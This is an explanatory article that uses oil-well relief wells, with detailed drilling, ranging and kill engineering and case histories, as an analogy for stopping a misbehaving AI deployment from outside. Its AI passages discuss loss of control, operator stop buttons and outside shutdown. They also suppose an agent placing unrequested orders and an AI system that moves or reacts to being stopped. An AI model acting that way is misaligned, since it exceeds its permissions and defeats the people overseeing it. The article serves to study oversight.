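# Relief wells as a model for stopping a misbehaving AI deployment from outside

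## What is a relief well, and what is being compared with it?

A relief well is a second well that engineers drill towards an oil or gas well that is out of control. They start it several hundred metres away, steer it underground until it meets the first well, called the target well, and pump heavy fluid through it until the flow stops. They then seal the target well permanently with cement. Few of the wells that companies drill each year fail badly enough to need a relief well, but crews still drill some every year, according to *Relief well planning for subsea applications* (2024), a guide from the International Association of Oil & Gas Producers (IOGP).

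A relief well works without relying on the equipment that has failed. An AI system in use can also misbehave, and the organisation running it may be unable or unwilling to stop it. A corrective system would be built and run separately, and could stop or restrict the AI deployment without that organisation's help. Whether a relief well is a good model for such a system depends on how wells fail and what an AI deployment consists of.

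### Pressure, mud and steel

Oil and gas fill the pores of buried rock under high pressure. Deepwater drillers commonly meet pressures above 10,000 pounds per square inch (psi), hundreds of times the pressure at the surface. The psi figure comes from the *Chief Counsel's Report* (2011) of the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, the US body that investigated the 2010 blowout of BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico.

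A hole drilled into that rock gives the oil and gas a way up. During drilling, the main thing holding them down is the weight of a dense fluid called drilling mud. The crew pumps the mud down the drill pipe and out through the bit, and it returns up the gap around the pipe, carrying the crushed rock with it. The pressure it exerts at the bottom of the hole, in psi, is roughly 0.052 times its density in pounds per gallon times the depth in feet. A 10,000-foot column of seawater, at 8.6 pounds per gallon, would therefore exert about 4,470 psi. Many deepwater reservoirs have pressures that only a fluid of more than 12 pounds per gallon could balance, which is over 6,240 psi at the same depth. Seawater would be too light, so crews use mud weighted with heavy minerals such as barite.

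They cannot simply make the mud as heavy as possible, because too much pressure cracks the rock and the mud leaks away into it. At every depth where the rock lies bare, the mud has to stay between two limits:

pore pressure < mud pressure < fracture pressure

Pore pressure is the pressure of the fluids in the rock, and fracture pressure is the pressure at which the rock breaks. Both usually rise with depth, and eventually mud heavy enough to hold back the fluids at the bottom of the hole would crack the weaker rock higher up. The crew then lowers casing, which is high-strength steel pipe, and pumps cement into the gap between the steel and the rock. Drilling resumes through the casing with a smaller bit. The steel is also useful if a relief well is needed, because the relief well's instruments usually detect it.

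A blowout is an uncontrolled flow from a well after its pressure barriers have failed. It starts with a kick, in which some oil, gas or water enters the hole because the mud pressure has dropped below the pore pressure. A kick becomes a blowout if nobody contains it. The crew can notice a kick because more fluid comes out of the well than goes in, but they have little time to act. Gas expands as it rises, so ten barrels at 5,000 feet can become more than 1,000 at the surface. The expanding gas also pushes mud out of the well, which lightens the column and lets more gas in.

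### The lines of defence

Mud, casing and cement are the primary barriers. The blowout preventer is the backup, a tall assembly of valves that latches onto the wellhead, the fitting at the top of the well. Some of its valves close around the drill pipe so the crew can pump in heavier mud and let the gas out slowly through a side line. If that is not enough, two bladed steel blocks, the blind shear ram, cut through the pipe and shut the hole completely. The crew can trigger the preventer from the rig or an underwater robot can trigger it on the seabed, and circuits on the device can close the blind shear ram if the lines to the rig fail. Even when the preventer works as designed, the rams need between 40 seconds and a minute to close, and the blind shear ram cannot cut the thick joints where two lengths of drill pipe meet.

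When the preventer fails, responders try to stop the flow from above. In a top kill, they pump heavy mud into the top of the well through the preventer's side lines, hard enough to force the oil back down. If the pumping doesn't overcome the flow, the oil pushes the mud back out. The National Commission's *Stopping the Spill* reports that several government scientists thought this was the more likely reason the top kill failed at Macondo.

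The other method from above is a capping stack. *Capping Stack*, an entry by the drilling contractors' trade association IADC, describes the one at Macondo as essentially a smaller blowout preventer installed on top of the failed one. Closing a cap stops the flow at the wellhead, but it also raises the pressure inside the well. If the casing has a hole further down, oil can break out sideways into the rock and come up through the seabed, where no cap can cover it. BP and the government held off capping Macondo for weeks because they feared this. Both methods therefore require a wellhead that responders can reach and a well below it that can withstand the pressure.

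A relief well meets the target well far below the seabed, often near the deepest casing, so it needs no access through the damaged wellhead. Engineers find the target by repeatedly measuring its distance and direction (ranging), then pump in fluid fast enough to overcome the reservoir's pressure (a dynamic kill). IOGP calls relief wells "the last line of defence" for blowouts where other methods look unsafe or ineffective. *Stopping the Spill* uses almost the same words for the blowout preventer, which is the last device that can keep a blowout from starting, whereas a relief well is the last resort for ending one.

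Although a relief well comes last in the order of methods, planning for it starts early. IOGP puts the choice of a drilling site among the first decisions after a blowout that needs a relief well, and BP was discussing a relief well the day after the explosion at Macondo, while its other attempts were still under way. Experts from industry and government told the National Commission's staff that relief wells were the only accepted method with a high probability of stopping a subsea blowout, even though they take months to drill.

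The name "relief well" comes from an older technique. Drillers once responded to a blowout by drilling ordinary vertical wells into the same reservoir nearby and producing from them as fast as they could. This drained the reservoir and relieved its pressure until the blowout died down. A modern relief well instead adds pressure inside the target well itself. The comparison with AI concerns the modern practice, in which the second well acts directly on the first.

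### A purchasing agent and its parts

Suppose a furniture maker hands its routine buying to an AI agent, a system that pursues a goal over many steps with little supervision. The company pays to use a model that belongs to a developer, the organisation that trained it. Training produced the model's weights, a very large set of numbers that determine how it responds to any input. The weights are stored on computers in a cloud provider's data centre, and the furniture maker's software sends requests there over the internet and gets answers back. Each running copy of the model is an instance, and several instances with the same weights may work on the company's orders at once.

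A model that only returned text could not buy planks, so the furniture maker has connected it to tools: a web browser, the stock database, an email account and a payment service. To use them, the agent needs credentials, such as passwords and digital keys, which carry permissions. For example, it may be allowed to spend 5,000 euros on an order but not to open a bank account. The furniture maker is the operator, the organisation that runs the system for its own purpose. An AI deployment is the model in use together with the computers, accounts, permissions and tools through which it acts.

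The set-up is ordinary. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, lists online purchases among the tasks that a popular agent already automates, and says that companies commonly deploy AI by building products on other companies' models. It also counts an AI system's access and permissions among the factors that determine how much harm a loss of control could do.

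Now suppose the agent starts placing large orders that nobody asked for. Halting one instance may achieve little, since another can be started from the same weights within moments. Cutting off the model doesn't reverse payments the bank has already accepted, and any other program with a copy of the credentials can still use them. The developer controls the weights, the cloud provider controls the machines, and the furniture maker controls the credentials and the budget. Unlike a blowout, which has one hole, even this modest deployment has several places where someone might step in, and a person who can act at one of them may have no power over the rest.

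### Loss of control

Runaway timber orders are a nuisance that a phone call would usually end, but researchers worry about a more severe case. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the term "loss of control" only when nobody controls what one or more general-purpose AI systems are doing and regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. Based on evidence published before December 2025, it judged that AI systems at the time lacked the abilities to cause this. It focuses on what it calls active loss of control, where a system's behaviour undermines the people overseeing it, rather than the passive kind, where people gradually hand over so many decisions that their oversight becomes a formality.

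Other papers define loss of control differently. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) sets a much lower bar, counting control as already lost when developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system's behaviour. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) treats control as relative and a matter of degree, so one group may have lost it while another still has it. This fits the furniture maker, whose agent ignores it while the cloud provider can still switch off the machines. But the stricter definition suits the comparison with wells better, because it depends on how hard it is to regain control.

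*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) uses the same definition but splits it into two cases. If regaining control is extremely costly, responders can still act, and they need a plan. If it is impossible, a response plan is pointless, and the only useful work is earlier preparation to prevent that situation. A relief well fits only the first case, because it is slow and expensive and requires that the target well can still be reached and filled.

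A corrective system would also be useful when an operator still controls its agent but refuses to stop it, perhaps because the agent is making money. Outsiders harmed by the agent may then need a way to stop it themselves.

### A stop button is a blowout preventer

Most operators would expect to stop an agent with a control built into it, such as a dashboard button, a spending cap, or a rule that halts the software when something looks wrong. In the comparison, these controls correspond to the blowout preventer. They are cheap, and any sensible operator would have them. They are fast because they sit where the trouble is, but that position also exposes them to it. At Macondo, oil and sand at high pressure wore away the preventer's parts while crews were still trying to close it. Similarly, a stop button in the purchasing agent's software works only if the software responds to it, the dashboard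 lists every instance, and someone at the furniture maker is willing to press it.

The corrective system corresponds to the relief well because it would have its own route to the deployment, without depending on the operator's software or consent. Gruetzemacher similarly separates automated kill switches, which he places among the mildest responses, from measures against the computing, network and power infrastructure that an AI system needs to run. Cloud providers and others already have some outside powers of this kind. These powers may not amount to a corrective system, because a cloud provider's switch, though outside the operator's control, is part of the infrastructure on which the deployment runs.

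This is an argument by analogy. Relief wells have decades of practice and published guidance behind them, while the corrective system is a proposal rather than an existing engineering standard. A well also stays in one place and does not react to attempts to stop it, whereas an AI system may move and may react. The analogy is useful only insofar as the features that make relief wells work can be reproduced for AI, and there are five such features to test.

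1. Separate construction. A relief well has its own casing and normally its own rig, and IOGP encourages companies to arrange access to one another's rigs because a blowout may wreck the rig on site. A corrective system that ran on the same cloud account as its target, or on the same model, might fail along with it.
2. Safe distance. The exclusion zone around an offshore blowout often reaches 500 to 1,000 metres. Metres mean little for software, where distance would have to mean that the deployment has no access to the corrective system and no permission to change it.
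3. The ability to locate the target. Survey records alone are rarely accurate enough to bring two wells together at depth, so engineers have to measure their way in. The AI counterpart is finding every instance and every working credential.
4. A stopping action that works. Reaching the target well achieves nothing if the pumps cannot deliver enough mud. Reaching one account or one server may likewise leave the activity running elsewhere.
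5. Preparation in advance. Before drilling a well, a company can carry out a feasibility assessment, a study of whether a relief well could reach it and stop the worst blowout it might suffer. If the planning yields no workable relief well, IOGP advises the company to reconsider the design of the original well. For AI, the equivalent would be to change a deployment before launch if nobody could show how to stop it from outside.

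## How does a relief well find and stop a well it cannot enter?

### Choosing the site

A relief well's rig must stand outside the danger area but close enough for the drillers to steer to the target. Offshore, responders set the exclusion zone for each blowout from gas measurements, heat, smoke and the risk of explosion. The usual 500 to 1,000 metres applies only where the well is not releasing hydrogen sulphide, which is so poisonous that even a small share of it in a large gas blowout could force a much wider evacuation, according to IOGP. Insurers also set a minimum distance, which *An introduction to relief well planning, dynamic kill design* (Ng, 2010) gives as typically 500 metres. Crews have nevertheless started relief wells as close as 125 metres to the target's surface site and as far away as 2,000 metres.

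The rig should stand upwind and up-current of the blowout, or off to one side, so that oil, gas and smoke drift away from it. It may also have to disconnect and leave quickly, with the riser, the pipe that linked it to the seabed, still hanging in the water. If the rig then moves over rising ground, the riser can hit the bottom and anchor it there. IOGP therefore suggests a site downhill from the spill when the seabed slopes. The sites for two relief wells should be far enough apart that a change in the wind doesn't stop work on both.

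Placing the rig farther from the blowout makes it safer but makes the relief well harder to drill. The hole has to reach further sideways, and once it leans more than about 60 degrees from vertical, instruments on a cable no longer slide to the bottom under their own weight. A shallow target leaves little depth in which to turn, so the rig may have to be closer. The crew may not discover that the site was a bad choice until they have drilled much of the well, and they must then plug it, move the rig and start again.

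### Choosing the point to hit

Engineers also have to choose the kill point, where the relief well will break into the target well, and they usually want it deep. Fluid that enters near the bottom forms a taller column and rubs against more pipe on its way up, and both add pressure. The pipe is also narrower there. Scientific American explained that a narrow pipe takes a smaller amount of heavy fluid to close but gives the drillers a smaller target. At Macondo the target lay 18,000 feet (about 5,500 metres) below sea level, and several experts compared it to a dinner plate, according to PBS's *Relief wells will work, experts say, but will take time* (2010).

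The instruments that locate the target well can usually find it only where it contains steel. If the drill pipe was out of the hole when the well blew out, the deepest steel is the casing shoe, the lower end of the last casing. Planners therefore usually put the kill point close to the deepest shoe. The rock there must be strong enough to withstand the pumping, and the cement behind the target's casing must be sound. Otherwise mud can escape up the outside of the casing instead of filling the well.

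### Why survey records are not enough

Nobody knows exactly where either well is. During drilling, instruments behind the bit measure the hole's tilt and compass direction, and the length of pipe in the hole gives the distance drilled. Surveyors use these measurements to calculate the well's path step by step from the surface, so an error at one depth carries into every position below it.

ICF International's *Recommendations for Improvements to Wellbore Surveying and Ranging Regulations* (2016), a study for the US offshore regulator, puts the accuracy of standard surveying tools at 0.1 to 0.2 degrees in tilt and 0.25 to 1 degree in direction. A constant tilt error of 0.2 degrees over 5,000 metres of vertical hole would misplace the bottom by about 17 metres, many times the width of the well. Errors can also arise when nearby steel disturbs the compass readings, the drilling assembly sags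 in a sloping hole, or the pipe stretches.

Surveyors describe this uncertainty with an ellipse, an area around the calculated position that should contain the real well with a stated confidence, such as 95%. The ellipses grow with depth and together form a cone around the calculated path. The relief well has its own cone. In the worst case, each well lies at the edge of its ellipse farthest from the other well, and a crew relying on the calculated positions could drill past the target. IOGP's remedy is to keep the combined ellipse, at the depth of the first search, no larger than the distance at which the instruments can detect the target.

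Crews can reduce the uncertainty about the relief well's position by surveying it repeatedly with gyroscopes, which find north from the earth's rotation, so nearby steel doesn't affect them. They can't resurvey the target because they can't get into it, so the uncertainty comes mostly from its old records, according to *Magnetic ranging*, a chapter in an e-book from the ISCWSA, an industry committee on survey accuracy. If the original crew took a reading only every 500 feet (about 150 metres), nobody can tell how the hole bends between readings, and the kill could fail for that reason alone. A company that saves money on surveying an ordinary well therefore makes a later rescue harder. An AI operator that kept poor records of where its instances run would leave a corrective system with a similar problem.

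### Measuring the way in

Ranging replaces the calculated position of the target well with a measured one. Passive ranging uses the magnetism that the well's steel pipe picks up from the earth's field. The polarity of this magnetism often changes at the joints between lengths of casing. The crew measures the magnetic field at a series of points along the relief well, and software calculates which target position would explain the distortions. *Wellbore Ranging Technologies, Intercept Application and Best Practice* (Goobie, Poedjono and colleagues, 2018) gives an example with 20 readings over 45 feet of hole. The ordinary survey instruments in the drilling assembly can take these readings, so the crew doesn't have to pull the drill pipe out of the hole.

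The drawback is short range, which Goobie and colleagues put at 20 to 33 feet (6 to 10 metres), while *Magnetic ranging* gives a practical limit of about 15 metres. The sensors also sit behind the bit, so the measured distance may apply to a point 75 to 85 feet (23 to 26 metres) back up the hole. For each degree of convergence between the two wells, the bit is about half a metre closer to the target than the measured distance. At 5 degrees, a reading of 3 metres would mean the bit was about 70 centimetres from the target.

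Active ranging makes the steel easier to detect. The crew usually pulls out the drill pipe and lowers an electrode on a cable. The electrode sends an alternating current into the rock. Steel conducts far better than rock, so current that reaches the target's casing runs along it and creates a magnetic field, which sensors in the relief well measure. The relief-well specialists ICF International interviewed put the usual reach at 100 to 150 feet (30 to 45 metres), with an error of about 25% near the limit and about 5% within 30 feet. Pulling the pipe out and running it back in can add one or two days on a deep well. In 2016 ICF International found only one commercial system of this kind that worked without access to the target.

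Engineers commonly find the target with an active tool, drill on with passive ranging, and return to the active tool for the final approach, where its accuracy improves. Historically, a relief well has often taken 12 to 20 ranging runs, spaced more closely as the wells converge. Oil & Gas Journal's *BP spill* (2010) reported that BP had made three runs at Macondo and planned another 8 to 12. After each run, engineers adjust the target's surveyed path to fit the new measurement and revise the relief well's plan.

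Active ranging can fail in thick salt, because salt hardly conducts electricity. Passive ranging still works there, and a newer method that sends out sound and picks up the echo may work too. Goobie and colleagues describe a trial in the Gulf of Mexico in which this method reached about 160 feet (49 metres) through salt and detected both a cased hole and an open one. The trial used a well with known side branches, not a blowout.

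If there is no steel near the reservoir, magnetic methods can't locate the well there. The crew can aim for steel higher up, or drill as close as it can to the open hole and try to connect the two wells through the rock. *How to Drill a Relief Well* (Grace, 2017) calls the second option a geometric relief well and gives it a lower chance of success than a direct hit.

Too much steel is also a problem, because a ranging tool measures only the combined magnetic field of the wells around it. Dozens of wells may fan out from one offshore platform, so the crew could home in on the wrong one. As a rough guide, *Magnetic ranging* recommends that every other well be at least three times as far away as the target at the first measurement. Later measurements provide a check, since the corrections to the target's position should get smaller as the relief well approaches. If they grow, the tool may be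 picking up a second well, or the original survey may be poor.

### Five phases of the path

The relief well usually starts as a straight vertical hole and turns towards the target at a planned depth. IOGP divides the route from there into five phases.

In the approach phase, the crew drills on survey data alone. How far they can drill this way depends on the separation factor, which is the distance between the wells divided by the combined uncertainty in their positions. Below 1, the wells' uncertainty ellipses overlap and the wells could collide without warning. The ISCWSA recommends ending this phase at 1.2, which leaves a margin.

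The crew ranges for the first time in the locating phase. In a typical Gulf of Mexico design shown by Goobie and colleagues, this happens about 1,000 feet (300 metres) above the planned intersection. If the target isn't inside its expected ellipse, the crew may have to back up and drill one or more side branches to find it.

The crew then deliberately steers the relief well past the target, typically at a distance of 3 to 10 metres. Measuring from different angles before, during and after the crossing lets them triangulate the target's position much more accurately than they could from one side.

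In the follow phase, the relief well runs alongside the target, again 3 to 10 metres away. This gives the crew room to line up the two wells and correct mistakes. The follow phase needs to be longer if the ellipse is large or the detection range is short.

The last phase is the interception, in which the relief well slants towards the target over 30 to 40 metres. Planners normally keep the angle between the wells below 8 degrees, and Ng recommends 3 or 4. At 5 degrees, the relief well closes a gap of 3 metres in about 34 metres of drilling. A shallow angle makes a miss on the first attempt less likely. If the bit does miss, the wells are still nearly parallel, so the crew can steer back towards the target without plugging the hole and drilling a new branch.

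The crew lines the relief well with a last string of casing before drilling the final metres, and can steer very little after that. At that stage, the Macondo relief well was 4 feet (1.2 metres) to the side of the target and converging at 2.8 degrees, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *BP's first relief well 'perfectly positioned' from Macondo* (2010). At that angle, it had roughly 25 metres left to drill.

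When the kill point is shallow or the target lies nearly flat, the relief well may not have room to pass the target and then follow it. Drillers can instead aim for a near miss, drill 30 to 40 metres past the target, measure its position from there, then back up and drill a branch into it. This may take several branches, and each adds risk.

### Breaking through

If the kill point is in open hole, an ordinary drill bit can break into the target. If steel is in the way, the crew can cut a slot with a milling tool or set casing alongside and fire explosive charges through both pipes.

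The main sign of contact is a sudden loss of drilling mud from the relief well. The bit may also become harder to turn, the load on it may change, and magnets in the returning mud may collect metal shavings. At Macondo, the US National Incident Commander, Thad Allen, relied on the loss of mud, the pressure of the casing against the bit, and a pressure rise in a line of the target's blowout preventer. In Marine Link's *Statement on Macondo Relief Well Intercept* (2010), Allen said no single sign would necessarily have been conclusive, but together they showed the wells had joined.

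Contact also puts the relief well in danger. The pressure in a flowing well is far below that of a full column of mud, so mud pours from the relief well into the target. In one simulation that Ng describes, about 4,000 barrels (640 cubic metres) drained across before the pumps caught up. The mud level in the relief well can drop sharply, which lowers the pressure there. If the pumps can't keep up, oil and gas may enter the relief well, and it could blow out as well. IOGP considers preventing a second blowout perhaps even more important than controlling the first when a kill point is being chosen.

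Before drilling the last metres, the crew mixes the full volume of mud and has the pumps running. The relief well has its own blowout preventer, and its casing has to withstand both collapse if the mud drains away and bursting when the pumps push hard. The open hole below the casing should be shorter than 30 metres, because loose rock can cave in when the pressure falls. When the relief well reaches the target well, the crew pulls the bit back inside the casing so that it doesn't get stuck.

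An early collision is more dangerous because the last casing may not be in place and the pumps may not be ready. That is why the limit on the separation factor is strict, and *Magnetic ranging* warns of "two blowouts for the price of one". BP kept heavy mud on site at Macondo in case its relief well hit the target unexpectedly.

The relief well can also run into high pressure before it reaches the target. Oil or gas may have leaked behind the target's casing into shallower rock and raised the pressure there. Drilling into that layer can cause a kick, an unplanned flow of fluid into the relief well. Engineers therefore plan for an extra string of casing in case they have to seal that layer off.

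### The arithmetic of a dynamic kill

A dynamic kill has to bring the pressure at the bottom of the target between the same two limits that apply to drilling mud, with friction now added to the weight:

reservoir pressure < weight of the fluid column + friction < fracture pressure

The weight term is density times gravity times depth. Friction comes from the fluid rubbing against the pipe and the hole as it rises through the target well. *Method of dynamically killing a well blowout*, Blount's patent for the oil company Mobil, gives a formula in which friction rises with the length of the path, the density of the fluid and the square of the flow rate, and falls with the fifth power of the diameter. Doubling the flow rate therefore roughly quadruples the friction.

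Suppose a well is open at the surface and its reservoir, 3,000 metres down, has a pressure of 40 megapascals (MPa), or about 5,800 psi. A column of fluid at rest would need a density of 40,000,000 ÷ (9.81 × 3,000), or about 1,360 kilograms per cubic metre, to balance that pressure. Seawater has a density of 1,025 kilograms per cubic metre and supplies only about 30.2 MPa, so friction from the flow must supply the other 9.8 MPa. Friction rises roughly with the square of the pumping rate. If pumping 50 litres a second produces 2.5 MPa of friction, the required rate is 50 × √(9.8 ÷ 2.5), or about 99 litres a second. If the rock fractures at 46 MPa, friction must stay below 15.8 MPa, which limits the rate to about 126 litres a second.

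| Seawater pumped (litres a second) | Friction (MPa) | Pressure at the bottom (MPa) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 30.2 | The reservoir keeps flowing |
| 50 | 2.5 | 32.7 | The reservoir keeps flowing |
| 99 | 9.8 | 40.0 | The flow is just balanced |
| 110 | 12.1 | 42.3 | The flow stops and the rock holds |
| 126 | 15.9 | 46.0 | The rock is about to fracture |
| 150 | 22.5 | 52.7 | The rock fractures |

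These figures assume that the target well already contains only seawater. At the start, the well is full of oil and gas, which mix with the incoming fluid and change its weight and friction. Engineers therefore plan real kills with computer simulations of the changing mixture.

Seawater holds the reservoir back only while the pumps are running, so the crew has to replace it with something denser before switching them off. Mud of 1,400 kilograms per cubic metre would exert 41.2 MPa at rest, which is enough. But denser fluid also causes more friction, and at 99 litres a second this mud would push the total pressure to nearly 55 MPa, far above the fracture limit. The crew must therefore slow the pumps to less than about 59 litres a second by the time the mud has filled the target well.

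If the rock does fracture, the column in the well loses height and the blowout can start again. A crew could fracture the rock by stopping the gas too abruptly. Gas entering the target lightens the column, so when the gas stops, the column becomes all liquid and its weight jumps. Blount warns that with heavy mud at full pumping rate, the pressure could overshoot unless the crew slows the pumps immediately. Blount recommends starting with a light fluid, preferably no more than two-thirds as dense as the fluid that would hold the reservoir at rest. The extra weight and the lost friction then roughly cancel out when the gas stops. The seawater in the example is slightly too dense for this rule, at about three-quarters of the density of that holding fluid.

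IOGP's guidance instead recommends a mud that is heavy enough to hold the reservoir but too light to fracture the rock, with close monitoring of the pressure. For cases where the pumps are too weak, it describes a staged kill that reverses Blount's order. The crew pumps a very heavy fluid first and must switch to a lighter one before the rock fractures.

The example also shows why engineers want a deep kill point. Suppose the relief well could reach the target only at 2,000 metres, leaving 1,000 metres of oil below the junction, with a density of 800 kilograms per cubic metre. The oil's weight accounts for 7.8 MPa, so the pressure at the junction would have to be about 32.2 MPa. The seawater above the junction would supply 20.1 MPa, and friction would have to supply the rest over only two-thirds of the original length. The required pumping rate would rise from 99 to about 134 litres a second.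 But if the rock's strength is proportional to its depth, the rock at the junction would fracture at about 30.7 MPa, before the pressure was high enough to stop the flow.

Once the same fluid fills both wells, the pressure at the pumps has to overcome friction in the relief well, the connection and the target. Engineers therefore want a wide path down the relief well. Friction is useful in the target, however, and JPT's *Blowout and Kill Contingency Planning* explains that narrow casing there lowers the pumping rate required. A kill can still strain the equipment. The Montara blowout off Australia came from rock at normal pressure, yet killing it took almost everything the relief rig's pumps could deliver.

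Ng estimated that a second relief well would halve the pumping rate for each well and cut the pump pressure by about 70%, but in 2010 he knew of no clear case in which two relief wells had killed a single flowing zone. If a capping stack is in place and the target well is sound, the stack's valve can keep back pressure on the well while the relief well pumps slowly, so less friction is needed. Crews on two vessels then have to coordinate the pump and the valve.

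### From pumping to plugging

IOGP divides the operation into five phases, though it expects crews to adapt them to the blowout.

1. Ramp-up. With the relief well already full of mud and the wells connected, the crew increases the pumping rate. Most of the fluid goes down the space around the drill pipe, where there is more room. A slow trickle down the pipe itself lets the crew work out the pressure at the bottom from a gauge at the surface.
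2. Dynamic kill. The crew holds the required rate until the pressure at the bottom exceeds the reservoir's and the inflow stops.
3. Ramp-down. It reduces the rate gradually, keeping the pressure between the reservoir's and the fracture limit.
4. Slow circulation. Pumping continues until the remaining oil and gas have left the well. Below the junction they change places with the mud only slowly, and if the crew stops too soon, a deep gas bubble can rise, push mud out and restart the blowout.
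5. Static condition. The crew stops the pumps once the weight of the fluid alone holds the reservoir, and watches the well to make sure.

Blount's patent includes the log of a real kill, at a depth close to that of the worked example. The gas lay about 2,940 metres down at 49 MPa, and engineers expected the rock to fracture at about 58.6 MPa. The relief well ended about 8 metres from the target, and the crew pumped in hydrochloric acid to open a path through the rock between them. The crew then pumped in fresh water at an increasing rate. After 34 minutes, at about 225 litres a second, the fire at the wellhead was essentially out. The rate peaked at about 330 litres a second, when the pumps were delivering about 13 megawatts. When the crew slowed the pumps to about 210 litres a second, the well caught fire again.

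The gauge readings, plus the weight of the water in the tubing, imply that the pressure at the bottom of the relief well never got much above 45 MPa during the water stage. The pressure in the target must have been lower still, so the reservoir was never fully held back, even while the fire was out. The kill came 86 minutes after the start, once mud of about 1,740 kilograms per cubic metre was filling the target. An even heavier mud followed. By the same calculation, the pressure later peaked at about 57 MPa, just under the estimated fracture limit, and the crew eventually slowed the pumps to about 4 litres a second. Blount cites this as an example of killing a well with light fluid first, but judging by the log, the water seems only to have weakened the blowout, and the mud to have stopped it. Anyone stopping an AI deployment from outside could likewise be misled if activity dies down while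 its source is still running.

Mud holds the well only while it stays in place, so the crew finishes by sealing the well with cement. IOGP describes a barrier that spans the hole from rock to rock, at a depth where the surrounding rock is itself impermeable. Getting the cement to the right place from the side is difficult. The crew may cut a large window in the target well's casing and push a narrow pipe through it, or make two sets of holes between the wells, so that cement flows into the target through one set while the displaced fluid returns through the other. It can then test the plug with pressure from above and below. The relief well needs plugging too, or fluid could move between the two wells underground. Companies usually abandon both wells, although they have turned some relief wells into producing wells.

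## How often have relief wells worked, and how long did they take?

Most blowouts end long before a relief well could reach them. The best figures come from the Minerals Management Service (MMS), which regulated US offshore drilling at the time of Macondo. *Absence of fatalities in blowouts encouraging in MMS study of OCS incidents* (Drilling Contractor, 2007), by three MMS staff, reviews every blowout during oil and gas drilling in US federal waters from 1992 to 2006. There were 39 blowouts in 15,077 wells, or one for every 387.

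Crews stopped 20 of the 39 blowouts by pumping in mud or cement or by closing mechanical equipment. Another 14 bridged, meaning sediment fell into the hole and sealed it. The other five flowed until a pocket of gas ran out. (The article's text gives thirteen, but its chart gives five, or 13%, and only five brings the total to 39.) Nearly half of the blowouts therefore ended on their own. Companies began relief wells for two of the 39, but in both cases another method worked first.

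The blowouts usually ended too soon for a relief well to help. About half stopped within a day, and the longest lasted 11 days. At Macondo, BP took 12 days to start drilling its first relief well. An earlier MMS study covered 87 blowouts from 1971 to 1991. Some of those lasted longer, but bridging ended almost three-quarters of the 87.

These numbers mostly describe the easier cases. Shallow gas played a part in about half of the later blowouts, and more than half began before the well was 5,000 feet (about 1,500 metres) deep, above the reservoirs that companies were drilling for. Both studies also left out blowouts that began after drilling, while crews were completing, repairing or producing from a well. Danenberger's *Outer Continental Shelf Oil and Gas Blowouts* covers both kinds for 1971 to 1978. Most of the 30 drilling blowouts were short and did little harm. The other 16 began after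 drilling, and blowouts of that kind had historically been the greater threat to people and the environment. The MMS figures therefore show that companies rarely need a relief well, but the evidence on how well one works against a deep reservoir that keeps flowing comes from individual cases.

### Ixtoc I and Saga's North Sea well

The Ixtoc I well, in Mexico's Bay of Campeche, blew out on 3 June 1979. Marine News (2015) includes it in a table of offshore blowouts that spilled at least 100,000 barrels. Mexico's state oil company, Pemex, drilled two relief wells but did not control the blowout until March 1980, more than nine months after it began.

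Ten years later the Norwegian company Saga Petroleum had a deep underground blowout in its North Sea well 2/4-14. In an underground blowout, oil or gas flows through the well from one layer of rock into another instead of coming out at the top. One crew worked from the surface with a snubbing unit, which pushes pipe into a well against its pressure, while another drilled a relief well. The relief well's bit entered an open hole 216 millimetres wide at a distance of 5 kilometres, and Saga regained control. *Relief-well planning and drilling for a North Sea underground blowout*, a paper by engineers from Saga and the ranging company Vector Magnetics, describes this as the first relief well known to have hit and killed its target without the crew plugging part of the hole and redrilling it after ranging.

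### Montara: four failures and a fire

Second tries did not end with Saga. On 21 August 2009, oil and gas burst out of a well on the Montara platform in the Timor Sea, north-west of Australia. Everyone on board escaped. The operator, PTTEP Australasia, decided within two days to drill a relief well, but the rig it chose had to come from Singapore. Drilling began in mid-September, about 2 kilometres from the platform. The Montara Commission of Inquiry (2010), set up by the Australian government, recorded each attempt to hit the target:

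- On 6 October the relief well passed about 4.5 metres from it.
- On 13 October the second attempt missed by about 0.7 metres.
- On 17 October the third missed by about 0.53 metres.
- On 24 October the fourth failed when a whipstock, a wedge that pushes the drill bit sideways, stuck about 30 metres short of its destination.
- On 1 November the fifth attempt hit the well.

After each of the three misses, the crew plugged the end of the hole with cement and drilled a new branch. The first branch was part of the plan, which was to locate the target, plug back and then drill into it. The inquiry did not blame PTTEP for the number of attempts, having heard that relief wells often miss several times. It was more critical of the company's public estimates of how long the work would take.

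The well kept flowing after the crew hit it. Their mud, 1.3 times as dense as water, reduced the flow but ran out before it could kill the well. They pumped in seawater to keep up the pressure while PTTEP looked for more mud. Less than three hours after the interception, the platform caught fire, and the flames spread to the drilling rig standing over it. The well-control specialists had recommended a heavier mud, 1.6 times as dense as water, only as a back-up, because it might damage the relief well. The crew now had to mix it, which took two days. The flow stopped on 3 November, day 75 by the inquiry's count, after they had pumped in 3,400 barrels of the heavier mud.

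Nobody established what lit the gas. PTTEP's Andrew Jacob told the inquiry that the interception might have drawn more gas into the well, but he did not think the seawater was to blame. JRC's *Learning Opportunity Notification (LON)* (2023), an insurers' note on the accident, mentions speculation that the seawater had made the mixture more flammable. The relief well stopped the blowout, but too late to save the platform and the rig, which the fire destroyed. The insurance claim for property damage came to $300 million, and PTTEP estimated that up to 30,000 barrels of oil had spilled.

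PTTEP had considered capping the well at the surface. A crew would have had to board a platform surrounded by flammable gas, and the company put the chance of a death at 25 to 30%. It also expected a cap to stop the flow only 11 days sooner than the relief well. That estimate assumed the relief well would succeed on its third attempt, but it succeeded on its fifth, 15 days later, so a successful cap would have saved about 26 days. The inquiry accepted that the danger justified rejecting the cap, though it thought the company might have been able to consider the option further. But a company that expects its relief well to succeed sooner than it does will also underestimate how much time the alternatives would save.

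### Aliso Canyon: six weeks before drilling

The relief well at Aliso Canyon started late. On 23 October 2015, the Southern California Gas Company (SoCalGas) found a leak at one of its underground gas storage wells in Los Angeles. The well's inner casing had split and then parted. SoCalGas and its contractors tried to kill the well from the top and had failed six times by the end of November, according to the state emergency office, Cal OES. The local news site LAist reported seven failures over two months.

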